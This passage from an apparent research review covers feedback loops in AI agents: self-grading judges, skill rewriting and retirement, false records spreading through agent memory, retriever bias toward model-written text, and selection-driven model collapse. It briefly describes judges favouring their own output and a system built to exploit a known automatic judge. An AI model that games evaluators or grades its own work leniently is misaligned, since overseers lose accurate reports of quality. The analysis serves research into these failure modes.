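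An alternative is to run the agent with and without the skill and compare the success rates. If the judge passes the same fraction ℓ of failures in both cases, the measured difference is 1 − ℓ times the real one. It keeps the same sign, so a harmful skill would still look harmful.

The comparison is hard to interpret when the difference is near zero. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Gain*, point out that this result occurs both when the model no longer needs the skill and when it fails with or without it. They tested a published rule that retires any skill with a difference of less than 10 points in either direction. With Qwen3.6-27B as the agent, the rule removed 61% of the skills that the model no longer needed, but also 57% of those covering abilities that it still lacked. Skills in the second group need repair, or another model may benefit from them.

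Wang and colleagues propose retiring a skill only if the model scores at least 0.8 without it. Leniency has the opposite effect under this rule, because false passes make a useful skill look unnecessary and the system deletes it. To guard against tasks that are too easy, they trust a high score only if some other model benefits from the skill. This check wouldn't catch a judge that is lenient only toward its own work, and in their experiments Qwen3.6-27B also graded its own attempts.

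Some systems delete skills without judging their results. The agent in *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) removes a skill that it hasn't selected for five rounds in a row. A model call can also turn skills into standing rules, based partly on how often the agent has used them. Standing rules enter every later prompt, so the five-round limit no longer applies to them. A skill with an appealing description could become permanent this way even if nobody checked whether it helped.

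### Copying earlier answers

In *Self-Cleaning and Captured Anyway*, Chen and colleagues studied an agent whose memory, unlike the BIRD agent's, contained no grades. The agent answered from records in its memory and wrote each answer back as a new record. The memory was append-only, so the agent never deleted anything. The researchers planted false records at the start and let the agent run for 150 steps.

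They describe the model's behavior with a copy function,

γ(φ) = the probability that the agent writes a false answer when a share φ of the records it retrieved is false.

If the agent writes a false answer 30% of the time when one of the four records it retrieves is false, then γ(0.25) = 0.3. The function also depends on the model's own knowledge, since a model that knows the right answer may ignore a false record.

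Whether false records spread depends on a critical value of 1/*k*, where *k* is the number of records the agent retrieves. This value applies when the agent adds one record per step and nobody adds verified ones. A single false record in a memory of *n* shows where it comes from. If retrieval is random, the record comes up with probability *k*/*n*, and the agent then writes a false answer with probability γ. The new record is therefore false with probability γ*k*/*n*. The false share of the memory, currently 1/*n*, stays the same on average if

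γ*k*/*n* = 1/*n*, or γ = 1/*k*.

This assumes that the agent makes no mistakes when all the records it retrieves are true. With *k* = 4, a false record spreads if the agent copies it more than one time in four, even though the agent is right most of the time. At γ = 0.3, a rare falsehood has a growth factor of 4 × 0.3 = 1.2, which plays much the same role as the judge's weight of 1.1 in the simplest model of compounding. The false record spreads without any judge rating it above the true ones, because the agent retrieves several old records for each new one it adds, and any of them can influence the answer.

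### Two extremes instead of an average

In most runs, false records ended up either dominating the memory or becoming a small minority. Their share could not exceed 99.4% (159 of 160 records) because the memory never loses its last true record. Of 220 runs that started with 90% false records, only 3.6% ended with a false share between about 31% and 51%, compared with the 20.6% expected from an even spread. The split also appeared in runs that started with as few as 10% false records.

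The average outcome is therefore misleading. The mean false share described only 8.2% of the runs, by a criterion Chen and colleagues fixed in advance. Some memories become almost entirely false and others mostly recover, so a developer who saw an average of 50% might wrongly conclude that memories become half false.

To see whether the split came from copying, the researchers simulated an agent that wrote false answers at a constant rate, regardless of what it retrieved. This time 113 of 300 runs, or 38%, ended in the middle range. So the gap in the middle appears because a model that retrieves more false records becomes more likely to write another.

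They also tested 36 facts from Wikidata, a public database, using planted errors such as the wrong capital city. Comparing the measured copy rate with the critical value correctly predicted whether the false share would rise or fall in 353 of 360 runs (98%), and in 39 of 40 runs with invented facts in the same batch. Prior knowledge only partly protected the models. When every retrieved record was false, the models copied the falsehood 71% of the time for the third of facts they knew least well, and 41% of the time for the third they knew best.

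The 98% is less impressive than it looks because the copy function comes from the same runs whose direction it predicts, and false answers naturally accumulate in runs where the agent writes many of them. Better evidence is that a copy function measured on three topics also worked on 44 topics, if the researchers measured it in enough detail.

False records also took over in 85% of the runs with more capable frontier models, although Chen and colleagues had predicted fewer than half. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, this happened in all 20 runs. That model is now a year old. The facts were also invented, so the model had no knowledge of its own to check the planted records against.

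The results also depend heavily on how the agent finds its records. In the main experiments, it drew them at random. When the researchers ranked records by embedding similarity instead, the share of runs taken over by false records changed by 50 percentage points. They attribute this to the ranking returning the same records again and again, where random retrieval varies them. The BIRD agent and most other memories search by similarity, so a developer can't simply measure their copy rates and apply the 1/*k* threshold. (Chen and colleagues also tested several remedies, and adding verified records early worked better than adding the same number late.)

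Errors that agree with one another may be particularly dangerous. In the Wikidata runs, memories that came to hold several different false answers were 6.4 times as likely to end in the middle range as those with only one. The invented facts didn't show this pattern, so the finding is tentative. If it holds, it is a problem for self-written memories, because Jin and colleagues found that a model often repeats its earlier mistake when it answers a question again.

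### Thirty rewrites by the same model

An append-only memory keeps the right record, even when it is badly outnumbered, but rewriting can remove that record. Suppose one of the shop's analysts has written a skill on counting customers, with a note to exclude orders with status code 7, which the warehouse uses for test shipments. A model asked to tidy the document might shorten the note to "exclude invalid orders." The new version reads well, but the agent can no longer tell which orders to leave out.

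*How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied repeated rewriting with six models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5. Each model received a skill written by an expert, a one-sentence description of the skill's topic, and instructions to identify problems and improve the text, but no tasks, test results or grades. The new version always replaced the old one, so no judge chose between them. After up to 30 rounds, the same model used the rewritten skills as an agent.

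On SkillsBench, a set of 87 practical tasks that programs check, the average pass rate fell by 7.1 points after one rewrite, 10.9 after five and 14.6 after 30, with each round rewriting the previous round's version. About half of the drop therefore came from the first rewrite, and later rounds did less harm than early ones. Every model did worse after 30 rounds, by between 10.3 and 23.0 points.

By the end, some of the skills no longer helped. On LogicBench, a set of reasoning questions, accuracy fell from 86.2% to 71.4%, the same as without a skill. On MedCalc-Bench, which asks for medical calculations, it fell from 89.7% to 78.7%, below the 81.1% the models scored without a skill.

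### Which parts of the skills disappeared

To find out what a model would write by itself, Guo and colleagues had it write ten skills on the same topic without seeing the expert's version. They divided the expert's skill into items, such as paragraphs, list entries and blocks of code, and counted how many of the ten self-written skills contained each item. Averaged over the six models and three benchmarks, 23.1% of the items that appeared in none of the ten were still intact after 30 rounds, compared with 84.2% of the items that appeared in all ten.

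Small differences in each round can produce a gap this large. At a constant rate, losing 4.8% of the unfamiliar items per round would have left 23% after 30 rounds, and losing 0.6% of the familiar ones would have left 84%, though the actual losses were heavier early on. A model can easily put back a piece of standard advice, but when an item such as the status code disappears, the next version contains no trace of it.

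The language model GPT-5.6 Luna judged whether each item had survived, but its answers did not affect the rewriting. GPT-6.1 Sol repeated the check for 20 tasks and found a similar gap (52.5 points, against 49.5 originally). A bigger worry is that unfamiliar items may also be the most detailed. An item counted as lost if any of its meaning changed, and a sentence with three exact settings has more details that could change than a general reminder to check one's work. Guo and colleagues found the same gap within each type of item, such as paragraphs or code, but items of the same type can still differ in detail.

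Survival rates also can't show whether losing the items lowered the pass rate. It could have fallen because the rewrites were confusing or because the models added bad advice. To test this, Guo and colleagues took the skills from round 30, removed sentences with distorted versions of lost items, and made three new versions of the skills. One restored only the lost items that none of the self-written skills had contained, one restored only the rest, and one restored all of them.

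| Average pass rate | Original skill | After 30 rewrites | Familiar items restored | Unfamiliar items restored | All lost items restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SkillsBench | 40.2% | 25.7% | 30.1% | 34.5% | 35.8% |
| LogicBench | 86.2% | 71.4% | 75.0% | 80.4% | 80.6% |
| MedCalc-Bench | 89.7% | 78.7% | 80.0% | 83.1% | 84.4% |

On SkillsBench, restoring the unfamiliar items recovered 8.8 points, twice the 4.4 points from restoring the familiar ones. Restoring everything recovered 10.2 points, only slightly more than the unfamiliar items alone, so the amount of restored text doesn't seem to explain the gains. This is good evidence that losing unfamiliar knowledge caused much of the decline.

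It isn't the whole cause, since the fully restored skills still scored 4.4 points below the originals. The difference between the two partial restorations is also modest on SkillsBench alone, at about 23 of 522 runs if each of the six agents attempted each task once. The other two benchmarks have many more questions and show the same order, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. (Guo and colleagues also found that marking the unfamiliar items in the original skill raised the SkillsBench pass rate by 4.8 points.)

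No step in the experiment scores versions or chooses between them, but the model still made judgments. The instruction to identify problems can lead it to treat anything unusual as a mistake. Asking the model only to restate the skill would show how much of the loss comes from this instruction and how much from rewriting alone.

It is also unclear how far these habits are specific to each model. Guo and colleagues compared a model's rewrites with skills the same model wrote, but different models may write much the same standard advice. If so, handing the skill to a different model each round wouldn't prevent the loss. A test could compare each model's rewrites with the other models' self-written skills as well as its own.

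The result matters for products that already let models edit their own instructions. Guo and colleagues note that, by default, Hermes Agent edits skills without testing them. Its skills might not decline at the same rate, because Hermes edits them after reviewing recent work, which could supply new information. The optional pass in which a model merges overlapping skills is closer to the experiment. Nous Research leaves this pass off by default because of its cost and because it makes broad changes to the library. Users can also pin a skill to protect it from the agent's edits.

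### Removing or replacing the judge

Suppose a developer adds a judge to the rewriting loop, so that the model keeps a new version of a skill only if it prefers it to the old one. After 30 rounds, the skills look like the model's own writing and the pass rate has fallen by 15 points. The skills lost almost as much without a judge, so self-preference may not explain the decline. The judge may have added nothing to the decline, or may even have prevented a larger one. To find out, the developer would have to run the same loop without the judge.

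For a growing memory, removing the judge can mean admitting entries at random, at the same rate at which the judge admitted them. Otherwise the two memories would differ in size as well as in selection. Imagine that the shop's index starts with equal numbers of the agent's queries and the analysts', and that after 20 rounds the results are:

| How queries enter the index | Agent's share |
|---|---|
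| The agent's own model judges them | 80% |
| An unrelated model judges them | 73% |
| At random | 70% |

Here 20 of the 30 points would have appeared without any verdict, perhaps because the agent writes more queries or copies its old ones. Another 3 points would have appeared with either judge. At most 7 would depend on which model judged, and some of those might not come from self-preference, since the unrelated model could be better at spotting wrong queries.

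The method in *The Blind Curator* offers a cleaner replacement. On a benchmark with known answers, researchers could generate artificial verdicts that don't depend on who wrote a query but pass right and wrong queries at the same overall rates as the agent's own model. If the agent's share grew faster with the real judge, the judge's unequal treatment of authors would be the likely cause. To tell favoritism from shared mistakes, researchers would still need to swap in equally wrong queries from another model, as Roytburg and colleagues did with single verdicts.

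Each version also needs many runs. If runs tend toward one extreme or the other, two identical systems can get very different results by chance. When Chen and colleagues went from three random starting points to 44, the rate at which false records took over in their unmodified system changed by as much as 68 percentage points, far more than the 7 points in this example.

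## Search systems that favor model-written text

Search engines may favor model-written text, so the results for an agent's queries can be skewed toward it before an LLM judge reads them. This source bias differs from self-preference because the favored text usually comes from an unrelated model. In the most common tests, Meta's chat model Llama 2 wrote the passages, while most of the search models descend from BERT, a small Google model trained to fill in missing words.

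### Two versions of the same passage

Dai and colleagues, who gave source bias its name, had Llama 2 rewrite human passages without changing their meaning. They put both versions in one index and checked which one came out higher. Xion and Nejdl (2026), in *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, repeated the test with three retrievers (embedding models trained for search). They scored each ranking twice, counting only the human passages as correct the first time and only the rewritten ones the second. The score is NDCG, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more credit for relevant results near the top. The bias is then

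Relative Δ = (human score − model score) / (average of the two scores).

(The formula printed in the paper divides by the sum of the scores, but the reported results match division by the average.)

One of the three retrievers was a version of Contriever trained on human relevance labels. On SciFact, a set of scientific claims, its top result was a relevant human passage for 24% of the claims and a relevant rewritten one for 31%. Relative Δ was therefore −7/27.5, or −25.5%. It was negative for all three retrievers on both datasets. Over the top five results, Contriever's relative Δ on SciFact shrank to −5.5%, presumably because both versions of a passage often make the top five. The bias therefore matters most when a system uses only the first result or two.

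Cocktail, a benchmark also from Dai and colleagues, is a collection of datasets with such pairs. In *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026) used 14 of these datasets and a simpler measure based only on who wrote the top five results. Position *i* has a weight of 1/log₂(1 + *i*), and the measure is the human share of the total weight minus the model share. It runs from −1, when model-written text fills all five places, to 1. If model-written passages take the first two places and human ones the other three, the measure is −0.11.

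Pairing an original passage with its rewrite holds the meaning roughly constant, but the quality of the writing can still differ. If the rewrite is clearer, human searchers might prefer it too, so some source bias may be justified.

### Low perplexity as the cause

In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) attribute the bias to perplexity, which may also contribute to self-preference. They had Llama 2 rewrite passages at different temperatures, a setting that controls how randomly the model picks its words. At lower temperatures the text was more predictable, or lower in perplexity, and the retriever ANCE gave it higher relevance scores. The correlation between perplexity and score was below −0.8 on all three datasets. But this correlation is between averages at each temperature, so it doesn't show how much perplexity matters for a single passage.

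To estimate the size of the effect, Wang and colleagues first predicted each passage's perplexity from its source (human or model), then predicted its relevance score from that result. The estimate was negative in 16 of 18 combinations of retriever and dataset, and statistically significant in ten of them. However, with only two sources, this procedure amounts to a single division:

effect = (average score of model text − average score of human text) / (average perplexity of model text − average perplexity of human text).

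Model text usually has lower perplexity, so the estimate is negative whenever the retriever favors model text, whatever the reason. It isolates the effect of perplexity only if a passage's source affects its score in no other way, such as through length or vocabulary.

Later tests found a weaker link between perplexity and ranking. Xion and Nejdl measured perplexity with the retrievers themselves, by reattaching the part of BERT that predicts words. The more predictable version of a passage scored higher about half the time, no better than chance, and only 42% of the time for Contriever on SciFact. If perplexity drove the rankings, that version should usually score higher. However, the reattached part was trained to work with the original BERT, so its perplexities may be unreliable once the rest of the model has changed.

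Huang and colleagues found correlations of only −0.02 to −0.03 between perplexity and score across about 57.6 million query-passage pairs. Most differences in score probably reflect topic, so perplexity could still determine which of two versions of the same passage scores higher. Huang and colleagues also tested a correction from Wang and colleagues that subtracts the estimated effect of perplexity from each score, and found that 64.5% of the bias remained on average.

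### Training on relevance labels

The other explanation is that retrievers learn the bias from their training data. A retriever typically trains on questions, each paired with a passage that people marked as relevant and others that serve as wrong answers. In MS MARCO, the most widely used collection, the relevant passages tend to be polished answers, while the others come from a less polished set. Huang and colleagues found that the relevant passages had lower perplexity and slightly rarer words than the rest. Model-written text differed from human text in the same two ways.

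A retriever can therefore learn polish as a shortcut to relevance. Under the usual training objective, the ideal score for a passage is, apart from a constant for each question,

log [P(content | relevant) / P(content | other)] + log [P(style | content, relevant) / P(style | content, other)].

The second term disappears only if relevant passages and wrong answers with the same content have the same style. Suppose 60% of the relevant passages are polished, compared with 50% of the wrong answers. Polish then adds log(0.6/0.5), or 0.18, to a passage's score, while a lack of polish subtracts 0.22. A polished rewrite would therefore score 0.4 higher than a rough human original that contains the same information. In this account, low perplexity is one sign of the favored style, and the retriever may not be responding to perplexity itself.

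Huang and colleagues compared 13 retrievers on Cocktail to test the explanation. The five trained mainly on relevance labels favored model-written text in all 70 combinations of retriever and dataset, and 61 of these results were statistically significant. These five retrievers had an average bias of about −0.10. The other eight did not share a bias in either direction. SimCSE, which was trained without labels, favored human text on 13 of the 14 datasets.

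The researchers then took SimCSE and two other retrievers that had been trained without labels, and trained them on MS MARCO's labels. SimCSE's average bias went from +0.17 to −0.09. Across all three, the bias moved toward model text in 34 of 42 cases. In the other eight, the retriever already favored model text and favored it less after training. Training on these labels therefore seems to produce a moderate preference for model text rather than push every retriever further in the same direction.

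Xion and Nejdl saw a similar pattern when they tested four retrievers on two datasets. After training on MS MARCO, seven of the eight results favored model text, although training had moved three of the eight toward human text. Some of this evidence is weak because the training seems to have damaged several retrievers. One ranked a relevant passage first for 46% of the SciFact claims before training but only 10% afterward, and its Relative Δ of −75.9% is based on only 29 claims. The Contriever result is more convincing because it comes from a working public version. Its Relative Δ on SciFact went from +19.9% when trained without labels to −25.5% when trained with them.

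The best evidence about the mechanism comes from changing only the wrong answers. Huang and colleagues trained BERT on MS MARCO in four ways:

| Source of the wrong answers | Average bias | Search quality (NDCG, top five) |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant passages for other questions, not chosen for similarity | −0.023 | 0.475 |
| Relevant passages for other questions, chosen for similarity to the query | −0.023 | 0.478 |
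| A mix of other questions' relevant passages and similar ones from the whole collection | −0.097 | 0.493 |
| Similar passages from the whole collection | −0.109 | 0.487 |

Most of the average bias disappeared when both sides of the comparison were polished answers, even if the wrong answers were hard to tell from the right ones. The averages exaggerate the improvement because opposite biases on different datasets cancel out. Regardless of direction, the bias was about half as large with the first method as with the last. The first method also made search slightly worse.

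Length also explains part of the bias. On most Cocktail datasets, the model-written passages are 2 to 19% shorter than the originals, and retrievers often favor short text. Huang and colleagues therefore had a Qwen model write new versions that were 3 to 45% longer than the originals. The five label-trained retrievers still favored model text in 64 of 70 combinations, but their average bias shrank from about −0.10 to −0.05. Because the new passages are longer than the originals instead of matching them, and come from a different model, it is uncertain how much of the bias is due to length alone.

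Some training data has the opposite effect. After Xion and Nejdl trained their four retrievers on NQ320K, a set of questions with Wikipedia answers, all four favored human text, including two that had strongly favored model text before. Contriever's preference for human text, measured by Relative Δ, rose from +17.7% to +96.4%. But another retriever, trained only on Natural Questions, the source of NQ320K, favored model text on all 14 datasets in Huang and colleagues' tests, with an average bias of −0.263.

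The conflict may come from different wrong answers in training, or from the way Xion and Nejdl tested their retrievers. Their test index contained the human passages the retrievers had trained on, while the rewritten versions were new to them. When they trained the retrievers on the rewritten versions instead, seven of eight results favored model text. If retrievers favor passages they have trained on, a search team that keeps retraining on its own index would strengthen its retriever's preference for whichever source already makes up most of that index.

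### Ten rounds of adding answers to the index

*Spiral of Silence* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) simulated a loop missing from the experiments above, in which search results feed back into the index. The simulation used 200 questions from each of four sets of factual questions and started with an index of human-written text. In the first round, five chat models each wrote a background document of about 100 words for every question, without searching, and the researchers added these documents to the index. In each later round, the system retrieved five passages per question, each model wrote a new document based on them, and the researchers added those documents too. The simulation ran for ten rounds without changing the search method.

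After the first round, there were only five model-written documents per question, but they took 81 to 86% of the top five places with BGE, an embedding retriever. With BM25, a standard keyword-matching formula, they took 20 to 58%. After ten rounds, human text made up less than 10% of the top 50 results on every question set.

Much of this decline would probably have happened without source bias. The models added five documents per question in each round, which made 50 after ten rounds, exactly enough to fill the top 50. They also wrote each document to answer a specific question, while most of the human text was about something else. No new human text was added during the simulation, so the existing human text could fall in the ranking but not rise.

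Another version of the experiment supports this interpretation. Chen and colleagues used only BM25, a keyword method, and replaced the chat models with stronger ones as the rounds went on. According to *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?* (2025), keyword methods don't consistently favor either source. Yet the share of human-written text in the top five results on NQ, one of the four question sets, fell from 77.7% after the first round to 5.8% after the tenth. A large supply of relevant model text may be enough to crowd out human text, and source bias may only speed this up. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to add human and model documents at the same rate.

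In the main experiment, answer accuracy stayed roughly level as the share of human-written text fell. In the version with improving models, the share of correct answers on NQ rose from 29.5% to 33.7%, even though the share of questions for which BM25 found an answer in its top 20 results fell from 68.5% to 47.5%.

Search accuracy fell without affecting the models' answers because it fell on questions they were already getting wrong. In early rounds, the top five results for these questions often still included a passage with the right answer. In later rounds, documents repeating the wrong answer replaced it. For questions the models got right, nearly all of the top five results eventually contained the right answer. By then, fewer than 1% of questions switched between right and wrong from one round to the next.

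An agent's mistakes can therefore become entrenched while its accuracy stays stable. If an analyst at the shop had written a correct query for counting customers, it might end up ranked below 50 copies of the agent's mistake while the agent's overall error rate stayed the same. The index would still contain the correct query, but a better agent that read only the top results wouldn't find it.

Chen and colleagues also started some runs with documents that supported a chosen false answer. On NQ and PopQA, false answers came to outnumber correct ones, and later rounds undid little of the damage. In a separate test, they removed passages that an automatic detector classified as model-written. This kept more than 30% of the top five search results on NQ human-written after ten rounds. But answer accuracy fell on all four question sets, possibly because the detector also removed useful human passages.

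### When the ranker and the judge are the same model

A language model can also favor its own ranking of passages, even if it didn't write them. Deciding whether a passage is relevant is nearly the same task as ranking it, so a model that does both will tend to approve of its own results. Meng, Mo and colleagues tested this in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges* (2026) with eight rerankers from three families. They turned each reranker into a judge, either by using its "true" or "false" output or by counting every passage that scored above a threshold as relevant. Each judge then graded the original BM25 ranking of the search results and all eight rerankers' rankings of the same results.

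The judges tended to score their own rankings highest, followed by those from models in the same family. For example, the 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA put itself first and the 13-billion version second, while the 13-billion version did the reverse.

A reranker graded against labels made by thresholding its own scores will almost automatically get a perfect grade. If it sorts passages by score and labels everything above 0.5 as relevant, every "relevant" passage comes before every "irrelevant" one, apart from any passages left unlabeled or cut off. A reranker that scored passages by the number of commas would also get a perfect grade, so the self-assessment contains no information about quality. The result also doesn't require the model to recognize or favor its own work.

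The same judges can still be useful for grading other systems, though good agreement with human labels there doesn't show that a judge can fairly grade its own. Meng and colleagues compared the judges' ordering of search systems submitted to TREC, a long-running series of search evaluations, with the ordering from human labels. They used Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. One reranker reached 0.937 on the 2022 systems, above the 0.905 of a specialized judge based on GPT-4o.

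Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found a broader preference for rankings made by language models. They built comparison rankings directly from human relevance labels, then damaged some of them by swapping good passages with bad ones. For the 2019 TREC questions, the NDCG scores for the top ten results included:

| Ranking | Graded with human labels | Graded by Gemini 1.5 Pro |
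|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| Reranked by Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Sorted by human labels, then one pair swapped | 0.824 | 0.827 |
| Sorted by human labels | 0.892 | 0.864 |

The last ranking scores much higher under the human labels, but Gemini 1.5 Pro gave a higher score to the ranking from a related model. It also scored rankings by the older FLAN-T5 models above 0.864, so family preference isn't the only cause. The human comparison isn't neutral either, because the last ranking was built from the same labels used to grade it. Some of the disagreement could come from relevant passages that the assessors underrated.

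The scores show a hint of self-preference. When Gemini 1.5 Flash graded the 2019 rankings, it scored its own ranking 0.039 above the next best. Gemini 1.5 Pro gave that same ranking a lead of 0.019, and Gemini 1.0 Pro gave it 0.013. The three leads came in the same order for the 2020 questions, but the two sets total only 97 questions and the models are long out of date.

The judges didn't favor model-written *text*, however. Balog and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrite the passages in 4,000 query-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the new versions slightly lower relevance labels, if anything. RankT5, a reranker trained on relevance labels, showed no preference either, so such training doesn't always produce source bias. The judge's four-label scale may also be too coarse to show a small preference that would decide a close ranking.

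### Labels that train a ranker and then grade it

Search teams need relevance labels both to train a new ranker and to check whether it is better than the old one. If one model supplies both sets of labels, the check can't reveal that model's bias.

Suppose the shop's judge compares 100 pairs of queries, each with one from the agent and one from an analyst. The agent's query is better in 50 pairs, and the analyst's is better in the other 50. The judge gets the first group right but wrongly prefers the agent's query in 15 pairs of the second. The current ranker makes 10 mistakes, five in each group, and they are unrelated to the judge's. The shop then trains a new ranker that copies the judge exactly.

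| | Pairs ranked correctly | Pairs ranked as the judge would |
|---|---|---|
| Current ranker | 90 | 78 |
| New ranker | 85 | 100 |

The judge's labels show an improvement of 22 points, but true accuracy has fallen by 5. Detecting the decline would require labels from another source, because the judge would make the same kind of mistake on new pairs.

Balog and colleagues report that Microsoft has already retrained parts of its Bing search engine on labels from language models. Microsoft regularly compares these labels with those of trained human assessors, which gives it a chance to catch the models' errors. Balog and colleagues also describe a system built to exploit a publicly known automatic judge at TREC. The system placed fifth under that judge but 28th under human assessment.

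Circular grading hides a bias, but it doesn't necessarily make the bias grow. If the shop's judge never changes, the new ranker can copy its 15 mistakes, but nothing in this setup would lead it to add more, and a third ranker trained on the same labels would look like the second. The bias can compound if the ranker's choices affect later steps, for example when the shop trains the next judge on the top results.

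## Training on data that the model itself selected

A team that trains its ranker on a judge's labels can also fine-tune the agent on the queries that the judge passed. Two separate processes then shape the next model. The first is model collapse, the loss of quality or variety that occurs when developers repeatedly train models on model output. It comes from sampling and fitting errors, so it can happen without a judge. The second is selection, which moves the model toward whatever the judge rewards. Keeping old data in the training set limits collapse, but it doesn't correct the judge's bias.

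### Collapse without a judge

The simplest example, which Shumailov and colleagues studied in 2024, uses a bell curve instead of a language model. Each round draws *n* numbers from the current curve and uses their estimated mean and variance to define the next one. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the variance eventually goes to zero, so the last curves produce nearly the same number every time.

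The variance estimates are right on average, but each round multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a long series of such factors usually shrinks it. For example, a 10% rise followed by a 10% fall leaves 99% of the original variance. With 200 numbers per round, the typical variance halves about every 140 rounds. Rare values tend to disappear first because a small sample often contains none of them.

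Much of this depends on discarding the old data. Gerstgrasser and colleagues argued, also in 2024, that developers can limit collapse by adding each round's output to the earlier data instead of replacing it. In the bell-curve example, the expected variance then settles at a fraction

sin(π/√*n*) / (π/√*n*)

of its original value, according to a result of Kazdan and colleagues that Qiao and colleagues restate. The fraction is 99.2% with 200 numbers per round and 84% with only 10.

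*Large Language Models Suffer From Their Own Output* (Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf, 2023) was the first study of this loop in language models. It used logic expressions because a program can check whether they are correct. The model's output stayed correct but became less varied, and how much variety it lost depended on the share of generated data. Fresh data slowed the loss but did not stop it. A shop that checked only its agent's accuracy could miss this loss of variety.

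A model can also become more biased when collapse is under control. Holistic AI's *Bias Amplification* describes repeatedly training GPT-2, a small and very old model, on political news. The model leaned further right with each cycle, even under methods that controlled collapse. No judge was involved, so this is drift toward the model's own habits rather than self-preference.

### What selection does to the next model

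Image generators often offer four pictures for a request, and the user picks one. If the picks end up in the next model's training data, the users' taste shapes that model. Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, worked out what happens when this repeats. In each round, the model draws *K* candidates, and a chooser picks one of them, *x*, with a probability proportional to e^*r*(*x*), where *r* is the reward. The next model trains only on the picks. If *K* is large and the new model reproduces its training data exactly, then

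*p*ₜ₊₁(*x*) = *p*ₜ(*x*) · e^*r*(*x*) / Eₜ[e^*r*].

Here *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that the model in round *t* produces *x*. The denominator is the average of e^*r* over that model's output, and it keeps the probabilities adding up to 1. Apart from this scaling, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^*r*. If one style earns 0.095 more reward than another, its odds grow by a factor of e^0.095, or about 1.1, each round, as in the simplest model of compounding. The effect is weaker with fewer candidates. Starting from an even split, one round of choosing between two candidates raises the favored share to 51.2%, compared with 52.4% for a large *K*.

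The proof that reward rises is short. Write *W* for e^*r*. After a round, the new average of *W* is E[*W*²]/E[*W*], because each output now counts in proportion to its own *W*. Since E[*W*²] equals E[*W*]² plus the variance of *W*,

Eₜ₊₁[*W*] = Eₜ[*W*] + Varₜ(*W*) / Eₜ[*W*].

The average reward rises as long as some outputs earn more reward than others. If the reward has a maximum, the average can't rise without limit, so both the increases and the variance must shrink to zero. In the end, the model produces only outputs with the highest reward. Ferbach and colleagues prove a similar inequality for every *K* of at least 2.

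Only the variance of the *reward* has to fall to zero. In this theory, outputs that share the top reward keep their original proportions relative to each other, so a judge that gives every correct answer the same score does not reduce the variety of correct answers.

Consistent mistakes are also worse than random ones. Suppose an agent gets 54% of its queries right and trains each round on those that pass the lenient BIRD grader. If the grader's mistakes are random, the odds that a query is correct grow each round by a factor of about 1.18, the ratio of the grader's pass rate for correct queries to its pass rate for wrong ones. After ten rounds, 86% of the queries are correct. If the grader always makes the same mistake on the same query, the first round raises the share to 58% and later rounds change nothing, because the remaining queries all pass again.

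Ferbach and colleagues tested the theory on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photos in ten categories. In each of ten rounds, an image generator made 50,000 pictures, and 2,500 of them were selected for training. When the reward was a classifier's confidence that the picture showed an airplane, the generator ended up making almost only airplanes, as expected. In another run, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever category it rated most likely. This reward didn't target any particular category, yet the categories' shares became more and more unequal, presumably because the classifier is more confident about some kinds of picture than others.

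### A small bonus for the judge's own style

To apply the formula to self-preference, let the reward be quality plus a bonus:

*r*(*x*) = *Q*(*x*) + *b* if *x* is in the judge's own style, and *Q*(*x*) otherwise.

After *t* rounds, the odds of an own-style output with quality *Q*₁ against another output with quality *Q*₂ have grown by a factor of

e^(*t*(*Q*₁ − *Q*₂ + *b*)).

The sign of *Q*₁ − *Q*₂ + *b* determines which style takes over, and the number of rounds only affects how completely. The other style disappears even if its output is better, unless it is better by more than *b*, in which case the judge's own style disappears.

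So a small bonus can eliminate a style completely, but the harm to quality is limited. The winning output has the highest sum of quality and bonus, so it can be at most *b* worse than the best output the model could produce at the start. This loss is minor if the judge only slightly favors its own phrasing. But if the judge doesn't distinguish a query that counts orders from one that counts customers, the bonus for the wrong query is as large as the full difference in quality between the two.

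The bonus can also be negative, as it was for many of the judges that Yang and colleagues tested. Repeated selection by such a judge would push the next model away from the judge's style. When a model chooses only among its own answers, a bonus has an effect only if some of them are more typical of the model than others. Familiar, predictable wording would probably make an answer more typical.

### How much reference data holds the share in place

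Reference data come from outside the loop, such as queries that human analysts wrote. Suppose half of each round's training data are reference data, split evenly between two styles, and the judge picks the other half with a weight of 1.1 for its own style. If *s* is the current share of that style, the next share is

*s*′ = ½ · ½ + ½ · 1.1*s* / (1.1*s* + 1 − *s*).

From an even start, the share goes to 51.2%, 51.8%, 52.1% and 52.2%. It stops changing when *s*′ = *s*, which gives

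0.1*s*² + 0.425*s* − 0.25 = 0,

and the positive solution is 0.5237. The share therefore settles near 52.4% instead of approaching 100%.

This is almost exactly the effect of a single round of selection without reference data, and the match is no accident. Each round of selection adds about 2.4 points to the style's lead, and the reference data then cut the total in half. A lead of 2.4 points grows to 4.8 and falls back to 2.4. With less reference data, more of the lead survives each round:

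| Reference data in each round | Where the favored share settles |
|---|---|
| 50% | 52.4% |
| 20% | 59.1% |
| 10% | 68.3% |
| 5% | 79.1% |
| 1% | 94.8% |
| None | 100% |

Even 10% reference data makes a large difference, but the protection depends on how much of that data is already in the judge's style. If 60% of it were, a system with half reference data would settle at 62.2% in the judge's style.

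Ferbach and colleagues prove a general limit on how far such a system can move from its reference data, but the limit applies only if the selected data make up less than 1/*K* of the training set, where *K* is the number of candidates per choice. With four candidates, more than three quarters of the data must come from outside. The calculation above shows that much less outside data is enough when the bias is weak. In their CIFAR-10 experiment, two thirds of the training images were real, and the categories stayed roughly equal in size while the reward still rose.

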